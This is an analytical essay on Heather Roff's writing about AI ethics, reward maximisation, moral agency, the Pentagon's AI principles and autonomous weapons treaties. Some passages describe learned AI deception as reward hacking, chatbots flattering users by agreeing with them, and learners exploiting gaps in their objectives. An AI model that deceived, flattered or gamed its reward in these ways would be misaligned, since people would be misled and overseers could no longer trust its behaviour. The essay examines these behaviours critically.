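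The argument depends on the learner being "hedonistic". A mother who wants her children to be safe, not just to feel that they are, has no reason to plug in. Likewise, a learner whose objective was the state of the world would have no reason to enter the box. But Roff overstates her case when she says that the instruction to maximise logically entails such behaviour. In practice, training strengthens the actions that earned reward when the system tried them, so a system that never tried tampering may never have learned to do it. Roff herself says that the learner proceeds "purely by trial and error", without reference to any goal.

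A bigger problem is that the people in her examples aren't very good utilitarians. One neglects his children to play pushpin, and another jumps a queue because her own time seems worth more to her. Bentham would have told both to count everyone else's displeasure. Utilitarianism demands impartial concern for everyone's welfare, whereas a learner pursues one stream of numbers, which may have nothing to do with welfare. Roff knows that utilitarianism isn't egoism, and replies that for both the utilitarian and the learner, the good lies outside the agent. But the score in a boat race also lies outside the agent, and a learner pursuing it seems closer to an egoist who wants points than to a utilitarian.

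This limits what one can predict from the old objections. Roff also cites Derek Parfit's "repugnant conclusion", that an enormous population with lives barely worth living could count as better than a smaller, happy one. That is a danger only for a system designed to add up people's welfare, while the objections to maximising apply much more widely.

Her remedies mostly restrain the maximiser. The simplest are constraints. If the designer rules out any route through the vase, the system won't take one, however urgent the delivery. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) expresses duties in a formal logic called Expected Act Utilitarianism, for example that a system ought to avoid a playground in at least 75 percent of possible runs.

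If designers can write duties into a reinforcement learner, then building one doesn't commit them to utilitarian ethics. They could attach an enormous penalty to lying, and the learner would behave much like someone who thinks lying is forbidden. Roff answers this sort of objection by tracing the utility of modern decision theory back to Bentham, through John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's game theory, and holds that the concept still has the same content. Even if this ancestry is right, it doesn't settle what "utility" means now. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, a utility function records what an agent prefers, which can include keeping its promises.

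The similarity is therefore mostly formal, but two warnings still apply. A strong maximiser will tend to exploit whatever its designers left out, and choosing the objective is a moral decision even when it looks like a mathematical one.

Roff also considers giving the learner several objectives. She thinks this helps only if there is a principled rule for resolving conflicts between them, and that averaging isn't one. A value such as fairness might override the others. Designers also can't avoid the problem by having the learner infer its objective from what people want, because people may want bad things. In her example, a machine that faithfully served the values of a misanthrope who secretly longs to go around pinching people would help him plan it.

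Finally, she suggests satiation, a signal that the learner has had enough reward, which she connects with the virtue of moderation. She distinguishes this from satisficing, which she describes as a form of averaging. But satisficing usually means settling for a good enough outcome, which is very close to her own proposal. In the boat race, a cap on points would remove the incentive to keep circling but would give the boat no reason to finish.

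### Trolleys, moral agency and deception

Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, had already used the same mathematics to criticize the popular practice of applying the trolley problem to driverless cars. In that problem, a bystander can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. The bystander makes a single choice and knows exactly what will follow. But a car never has complete information about its surroundings, so Roff expects it to keep a set of probabilities about them and repeatedly choose the action with the best expected reward, observe what happens, and update. This is called a partially observed Markov decision process. To handle a trolley case, the car would need hundreds or thousands of practice runs, and somebody would have to specify the right answer beforehand, though philosophers haven't agreed on one.

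Patrick Lin defends trolley cases as a way to test assumptions, such as whether the number of people harmed matters, and points out that designers, unlike drivers, have time to think. This defence is stronger than Roff allows. She wants people to question the objectives engineers choose, and choosing them includes deciding how heavily to penalise different collisions. Imagining a crash is a reasonable way to find out what those penalties imply, even if the car will never face that exact crash.

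Roff thinks it is absurd to say that a car has a moral obligation not to kill. Her 2019 essay argues more generally that an AI "can never be a moral agent" and that the only moral agents involved are the people who design and use it. When Carnegie Council (2019) interviewed her about the essay, she said that holding a weapon responsible would be like trying her Roomba for murder for sucking up her cat. The philosopher Mathias Risse, who wrote for the same issue of the journal, is much more open to moral machines and had spoken of "carbon chauvinism", a prejudice in favour of minds made of flesh. Roff denied that she credited humans with any magic quality. She attributed the disagreement to both philosophy and technology.

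Roff told the interviewer that AI systems were "really dumb computational systems". In the essay she wrote that they could not yet learn general concepts and often failed entirely when moved to a new task. That was a fair description of most systems in 2019, but it is badly out of date, since a single language model can now translate, write software and prove theorems.

Her claim about agency doesn't depend on how capable the systems are, so better models don't refute it. She bases it on David Hume's point that no set of facts about how things are can establish how they ought to be. An AI learns only from facts, so in her view it can never arrive at a moral conclusion on its own. But children also learn from what they see and hear, and nobody infers from Hume that they can't grow up to be moral agents. Hume's point does show that a pattern in the data is not a justification. As Roff points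 out, a representative sample of how Americans treat minorities could be terrible training material, so designers may have to bias the data deliberately.

In the interview she gave a different argument, that we hardly understand our own minds and have no access to a machine's. This is a reason to be unsure whether a machine is a moral agent, but not to rule it out forever. She conceded that machine agency, if it ever existed, would probably look wildly different from ours. Her practical conclusion, that the humans who build and use a system are responsible for it, could hold whether or not the machine is a moral agent.

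Roff's *AI Deception*, published in IEEE Spectrum in February 2020, focused on deception that an AI system learns for itself because it helps to achieve a goal. Most discussion of the subject at the time was about people fooling AI systems, for instance by making a car mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign, or using AI to fool each other with fake videos. The deception that interested Roff is essentially reward hacking in which the system exploits a person. The system might send false information or leave something out, and it could do so without being a moral agent or understanding what deception is.

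The survey *AI Deception* (2023) later reported something similar in chatbots, which tend to agree with the user whether or not the user is right. The survey also counts repeating common misconceptions from training text as deception. That is a loose use of the word, since a system can repeat an error without gaining anything by it. Roff's idea of deception as behaviour that benefits the system fits the chatbots' flattery much better.

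### Human security, power and the arms race

Roff was more hopeful about AI in her chapter for Chatham House's *Disruption Anticipated* (2018), which first appeared in 2017. The chapter is about human security, the idea that security policy should protect people from fear and want, not only protect states. She thought AI could help governments and aid groups know about a crisis in advance, plan a response and give people the means to act. EMBERS, a forecasting system she cites, used sources ranging from tweets to restaurant reservations to predict significant events up to eight days ahead, reportedly with 94 percent accuracy.

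Roff's case for using software to plan peacekeeping missions is less convincing. The UN takes six to twelve months to plan and field a mission, and she saw no obvious reason why software couldn't take over most of the work of its field support department. But by her own account, the delay comes from politics and tight budgets, which better logistics wouldn't change.

By 2019 she was also warier of prediction in war. She told Carnegie Council that she hesitated to let a machine recommend a course of action in armed conflict, because wars are fairly rare and change quickly, and data from other situations may produce a bad recommendation.

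The chapter also considers who the technology could harm. Roff cites software for predicting reoffending that wrongly scored black defendants in the United States, and biometric records that aid agencies collect from refugees to prevent fraud but that a government could use for repression. She suggests testing such systems against John Rawls's principle that arrangements should most benefit the least advantaged, and wants the technology to be open source. But a government that wants to stop protests could also use a free forecasting tool.

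In the 2019 essay, Roff argued that power came mainly from expertise. Most of the necessary algorithms were old and freely available, she reasoned, so engineers had leverage. Her example was the Google employees who had forced the company to withdraw from future work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone video. She gave less weight to hardware and money, which have since mattered a great deal.

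Roff's best-known argument from this period is that competition in AI is not an "arms race". Mecklin (2019), in *Dealing realistically with the artificial intelligence revolution*, quotes her warning that describing the competition in military terms could lead to policies that "escalate rivalry between states". AI is useful across whole economies, and much of the competition has nothing to do with weapons. Her own 2015 prediction of an arms race was specifically about autonomous weapons, so the two positions are compatible.

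Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, agrees with her and adds a test. One scholarly definition of an arms race requires at least two rival states to increase their military spending abnormally fast, by more than 10 percent a year. An outside estimate put American military spending on AI research and development at $5 billion in 2020, about 0.7 percent of the defence budget. Even if that had doubled in a year, the whole budget would have grown by less than 1 percent. The test works less well for AI spending alone, which could grow very fast while remaining a small share of the defence budget.

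Paul Scharre doesn't find this very reassuring, because states can frighten each other into dangerous behaviour without an arms race. If one side automates to act faster, the other may feel compelled to follow, until events move too quickly for people to control. Fear of falling behind can also lead armies to skip tests. Because of schedule pressure, the V-22 Osprey aircraft programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of an aerodynamic hazard that later caused a crash that killed 19 people.

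Later events have supported Roff's worry about the language. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compared four ways of framing AI in press coverage from 2012 to 2020 and found that competition was the most common. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, show that this framing has since become official American policy, with the White House calling its AI plan "Winning the Race". They argue that there is no finish line and that rivals copy advances quickly, so a lead is worth having but rarely lasts. The main counterargument is that an AI able to improve itself might turn a small lead into a permanent one. Arbel and Tokson doubt this because they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and power, though their forecast could be wrong. They also quote Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who said of military AI that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh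 the risks of imperfect alignment".

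## The Pentagon's AI principles and her doubts about a treaty (2018–2026)

Years before Hegseth made that remark, in July 2018, the same department asked the Defense Innovation Board, an independent advisory committee chaired by former Google head Eric Schmidt, to write ethical principles for its use of AI. Roff joined the project as a "special governmental expert". In the 2024 Carnegie Council podcast, she called herself the primary author of the principles but added that hundreds of people had taken part. In the board's own account, which is consistent with hers, Roff and the members of one subcommittee did the writing.

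### Five principles

The Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles* came out in October 2019 after a 15-month study. The board held roundtables at Harvard, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, whose participants included Dario Amodei, then research director at OpenAI, and a representative of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. It collected almost 200 pages of public comments. In a classified session, it tested the draft against intelligence on how armies might use AI. More than 20 generals, admirals and senior civilians "cross-examined" the draft. Four months after the release, the Pentagon adopted the five principles in altered wording, published in *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*.

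| Principle | What the board proposed in 2019 | What the Pentagon changed in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | Human beings exercise appropriate judgment and remain responsible for the development, deployment, use and outcomes of AI | Added "care" to judgment; dropped "outcomes" |
| Equitable | The department takes steps to avoid unintended bias that would harm people | "Minimize" bias instead of "avoid"; dropped the mention of harm |
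| Traceable | Technical experts understand the technology and can audit its methods, data and design | "Relevant personnel" instead of technical experts |
| Reliable | Each system has a well-defined domain of use, and testers check its safety, security and robustness there throughout its life | "Effectiveness" instead of robustness |
| Governable | Systems can detect and avoid unintended harm, and people or automatic mechanisms can shut down one that shows unintended escalatory or other behaviour | Dropped "escalatory" and the reference to human or automated shutdown |

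The 70-plus-page supporting document for the Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles* explains what each principle demands. Roff's influence is easiest to see in the first. The board treats AI systems as tools without legal or moral agency and, citing her briefing paper with Moyes, divides human responsibility into layers before, during and after the fighting. It adds that a commander is responsible for using a system only if the choice was voluntary, intentional and informed. The board also wanted leaders to have time to back out of a crisis, and suggested copying the "circuit breakers" that halt trading when share prices move too far. Military versions might cap the force a system may use or require extra authorisations for some operations.

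The board avoided the word "fair" in the second principle because the military wants an unfair advantage over its enemies. It also wanted some bias, toward hitting enemy combatants and away from hitting civilians. Its main concern was that personnel software might learn to repeat the prejudices in old promotion records. For traceability, it proposed datasheets recording who collected a dataset, why, and when to stop using it, along with logs of who used a system and for what. On governability, it decided against requiring a complete off switch in every AI system because the military already uses weapons that nobody can call back after a certain point.

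The Pentagon's most important change was to drop the word "outcomes". Suppose an officer follows every procedure and a learning system still destroys a bus. Human beings are responsible for that result under the board's wording, but the adopted wording makes them responsible for developing, deploying and using the system, which they may have done properly. Roff worried about this gap in 2011. The Pentagon may have thought that "use" covered outcomes, and it also changed the board's "should" to "will" throughout, so the adopted text is not weaker in every respect.

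### Do the principles bind anyone?

The Next Web's *Pentagon unveils toothless ethical principles for using AI in war* (2020) pointed out that "appropriate levels of judgment and care" could mean many things and that the principles had little detail about the battlefield. The board had anticipated part of this criticism, quoting American diplomats who argued in 2016 that no single level of judgment suits every weapon, because the right level depends on things like the mission and how close civilians are. That is true, but it leaves the department to decide for itself what is appropriate. The board also wrote that it had not designed the principles to restrict the department's capabilities, which is an odd assurance to give about ethical principles.

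A better reply is that other rules can make the principles binding. The Defense Innovation Board made twelve recommendations for putting the principles into practice, including a senior steering committee, a ranking of AI uses by risk, and formal policy to make the principles last. The Pentagon carried out some of them. The 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09 requires AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be consistent with the principles, so a weapon whose AI doesn't meet them also violates the directive, which has its own review process.

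But the department can rewrite its own directives, and in 2026 it began to do so. The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, issued a new AI strategy on 9 January. According to Defense One (2026), its six pages do not mention ethical use and cast suspicion on the concept of AI responsibility. On 5 June President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, which orders an update of the directive. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, warned that this could signal a major policy change. In late July, Tan's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) was still arguing about what the update should contain.

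The directive was still in force in mid-2026, and so, at least on paper, were the principles, since leaving them out of a strategy doesn't repeal them. Some of their substance also survives in the June memorandum. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the memorandum requires fielded systems to be robust, steerable and controllable, with clear lines of accountability. But the critics were right that the principles depend on officials who want to apply them, and the officials of 2026 seem much less interested in doing so than those of 2020.

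### Trust, confidence and who does the testing

Roff's other project in 2018 was a paper with David Danks, a philosopher then at Carnegie Mellon who later took part in the board's consultations. They asked what it would mean for a soldier to trust an autonomous weapon. We trust a rifle because it is predictable. Roff and Danks argued that a truly autonomous weapon won't be as predictable, because it adapts to a changing battlefield. A soldier would need trust closer to what we have in a colleague, which comes from understanding their values, beliefs and dispositions. But the ways armies buy, train with and deploy weapons give soldiers no chance to develop that understanding.

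By 2024 Roff wanted people to stop using the word "trust". In September she published a post called "Why I Distrust the Word 'Trust'" in her newsletter, *The AIs of March*. On the Carnegie Council podcast she said that a weapon is not an individual and nobody has a relationship with it. She also thought trust spreads too easily. We tend to trust someone a friend recommends, and people similarly assume a product is good because a famous company with clever engineers made it. She preferred "justified confidence", meaning that testers measure how often a system fails under given conditions and report how sure they are of the figure.

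An example that is not Roff's shows how much testing this would take. If a weapon's true failure rate is p, the chance that it passes n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For testers to be 95 percent confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 uses, 0.999ⁿ must be no more than 0.05, which requires almost 3,000 trials without a failure. The result holds only for conditions like those in the trials. Roff illustrates this limit with a system trained in Mountain View, California, that goes from the desert to the jungle and encounters things that are new to it.

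Weapons that keep learning are also a special problem because each update produces a system that the 3,000 trials did not test. The Defense Innovation Board admitted that traditional testing and validation are insufficient for such systems, partly because it is so hard to define where they may be used. Checks would have to run on board while the system operates, which might not fit the rules for reviewing weapons. Even a system that stops learning before deployment needs new testing methods. The board thought that adequate testing "may in fact be impossible" when several AI systems work together, because they can get into too many different situations. The military also cannot simply copy technology companies, which often try out new models on live users, because doing so in a war would expose soldiers to unnecessary risk.

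Confidence is a better standard than trust, but it doesn't solve the problem Roff and Danks raised. They had argued that predictability was the wrong thing to expect from a truly autonomous weapon, and confidence measures predictability. The two views are consistent only if armies refuse to field weapons whose behaviour they can't predict, which is roughly what Roff recommends.

Roff also thinks people who can test these systems are scarcer than the machines, and that the military already struggles to find them for its central testing offices, let alone for units in the field. Her example was Replicator, a Pentagon programme to build hundreds or thousands of cheap, expendable drones and other autonomous systems. Officials talked about production and training operators, but said little about who would fix the machines when salt, sand or rust damaged a sensor. A unit far forward with poor communications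 would need its own maintainer, and repairing robots takes different skills from being a Navy SEAL. Sending machines back for repair would create a supply line that the unit has to protect. After a repair, someone must check that the machine still behaves as it should, since a new sensor may give it different inputs.

She called this the "boring" part of AI in war. It is a good practical objection to plans for vast numbers of robots, but a weaker one for drones too cheap to be worth repairing, which still need testing before use.

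### What she would permit

In the 2019 Carnegie Council interview, Roff described an autonomous weapon she thought could be acceptable. In her example, a commander has good intelligence that tanks are in a certain area, marks its boundaries, and sends a weapon to attack the tanks there. The weapon has passed a legal review and proper tests, and the commander has already judged proportionality and taken precautions. Roff thought such a weapon might even reduce civilian casualties.

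She would not field a lethal system that keeps learning after deployment, because it might learn to act outside its limits and nobody would find out until it was too late. It might also pick up odd behaviour from other learning systems it met. She accepted, as one solution, training the system and freezing it before deploying it. She also wanted AI kept away from any decision to launch nuclear weapons.

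The marked area matters in this example because the share of wrong targets depends on what else is there. Roff said that the right behaviour would be to identify a tank reliably, "within 95 percent". Suppose a weapon recognises 95 percent of tanks and mistakes 5 percent of other vehicles for tanks. In an area with ten tanks and ten lorries, it will target about 9.5 tanks and half a lorry on average. If the area instead contains ten tanks and 1,000 lorries, buses and tractors, it will target the same number of tanks but also 50 other vehicles, so more than four-fifths of its targets will be wrong. Since the weapon and its test scores are the same in both places, the first attack is defensible because of the commander's knowledge of the area.

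### Her case against a treaty

By the time of the 2024 Carnegie Council podcast, Roff doubted that a new treaty on autonomous weapons was either possible or useful. She thought the talks in Geneva had gone over the same issues for a decade because traditional arms control starts with identifying a technology to prohibit, and nobody could identify one for autonomous weapons.

Her main example is the Allied defence against German V-1 flying bombs in 1944. Radar tracked the incoming bomb, a computer calculated where to aim the anti-aircraft guns, and a fuse in each 90-millimetre shell set it off near the target. By her account, people only switched on the equipment and loaded the shells. She argued that if an autonomous weapon is one that selects and engages targets, this was the first. A ban would then also outlaw anti-ship missiles and missile defences such as Israel's Iron Dome, and she thought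 no state would sign it. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had said it was concerned about future systems, not existing ones, but Roff couldn't see the difference. Some cruise missiles, for instance, already use computer vision.

The example is slightly oversimplified, because a radar operator still chose which target to track before the automatic tracking took over. The general point still holds, since modern defences can also choose the target.

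Roff then went through the arguments for a ban. The claim that autonomous weapons are inherently indiscriminate is a technical one, she argued, and tests can refute it by showing that a weapon attacks only a certain type of tank. Better data might one day also refute the claim that a machine can't tell a combatant from a civilian, though she made clear that she was playing devil's advocate on this second point. The remaining argument is the moral claim that machines should never target people. Its supporters could appeal to the Martens Clause, an old provision in the law of war that invokes "the dictates of public conscience", but Roff didn't expect states to accept a whole prohibition on that basis.

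She also asked why existing law was not enough, given that it already bans indiscriminate weapons and disproportionate attacks and requires states to review new weapons. She expected the states that mattered to stay out of a treaty or ignore it. Every state with nuclear weapons has refused to join the treaty banning them, and many governments sign human rights conventions and then violate them. She expected more from agreements among like-minded states, such as the members of NATO or of AUKUS, the pact between Australia, Britain and the United States. These states could share information, agree on technical standards and keep their machines from attacking each other's forces.

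A treaty can regulate how armies use a technology without banning it, which gives supporters of a treaty a good answer to the V-1 example. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed limits on the types of target and on the area, duration and scale of use. The guns of 1944 would easily meet these rules, since they fired at flying bombs with nobody on board. Roff's weapon in its marked area would meet them too, because she had put the same sort of limits on it. She told the podcast that the real questions were how far away in distance and time human oversight could be and how much the situation might change in the meantime, and a treaty could settle both.

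A similar reply applies to her point about tests. A test can show that a weapon can be used discriminately in some places, but, as the lorry example shows, it can't prove the weapon safe everywhere someone might send it. Existing law forbids using the weapon where it would be indiscriminate. But each state reviews its own weapons and need not publish the reviews, so outsiders can't see whether a government asked the right questions.

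The record is mixed on whether powerful states would obey a treaty. Roff is right about nuclear weapons. But in 1995 states used the same UN convention that hosts the talks on autonomous weapons to ban blinding lasers before any army had fielded them, and the United States, Russia and China all joined. That ban was easier because armies had little interest in blinding lasers, far less than they have in autonomous weapons. Still, her alternative, an agreement within NATO, has the same weakness. It may stop allies from shooting at each other, but it doesn't bind Russia or China, the opponents who would supposedly ignore a treaty.

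This is far from her position in 2015, when she argued that even a war of self-defence would be disproportionate if a state fought it with autonomous weapons. Part of the change is in what she means by "autonomous weapons". Her early papers were about robots that learn, rewrite their objectives or plan campaigns, while the examples in 2024 were guns and missiles that find a certain type of object. Her own survey of weapons had shown her how gradually the second kind had developed. She had also watched ten years of talks produce no treaty. But she objected to weapons that learn in the field as firmly in 2019 as in 2016. She seems to have changed her mind more about treaties than about which weapons are dangerous, and in 2024 she said she was still undecided on much of this.

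### Will militaries keep oversight?

Roff's case also depends on her prediction that there would always be oversight, even if it was distant from the battlefield. She reasoned that armies want useful results, and she didn't know of any that would launch a lot of weapons without caring where they went.

Events in 2026 are consistent with this, but they show how little it guarantees. The Pentagon is expanding its use of autonomy quickly. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on 2 December that officials had set deadlines for a new command that Hegseth had proposed exactly two months earlier. Commanders will therefore oversee these weapons, but they may not know enough about each attack to judge it. That will depend partly on what the updated directive requires of them.

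The dispute with Anthropic was about who else may set limits. The company, which Amodei had by then co-founded and led, refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. In March the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. NTD's *Trump Issues Memo to Accelerate AI Use for National Security* reports that this kept the company from doing business with the government and its contractors. The June memorandum went further. Nguyen and Horowitz explain in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that agencies must end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their technology, and that accountability for AI lies within the military chain of command, not with outside regulators.

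A reasonable argument for this is that elected governments, not companies, should decide how a country fights, and Roff has always wanted identifiable commanders to be responsible. But in 2019 she had also counted on engineers to restrain the military by refusing to work on projects they objected to, and the memorandum makes such refusals much more expensive for their employers. It also weakens her case for relying on agreements among like-minded states, since these rest largely on each government's own policies, and the US government has shown that it can change its policy with a memo. It could also withdraw from a treaty, but it would have to do so openly and give the other parties notice.
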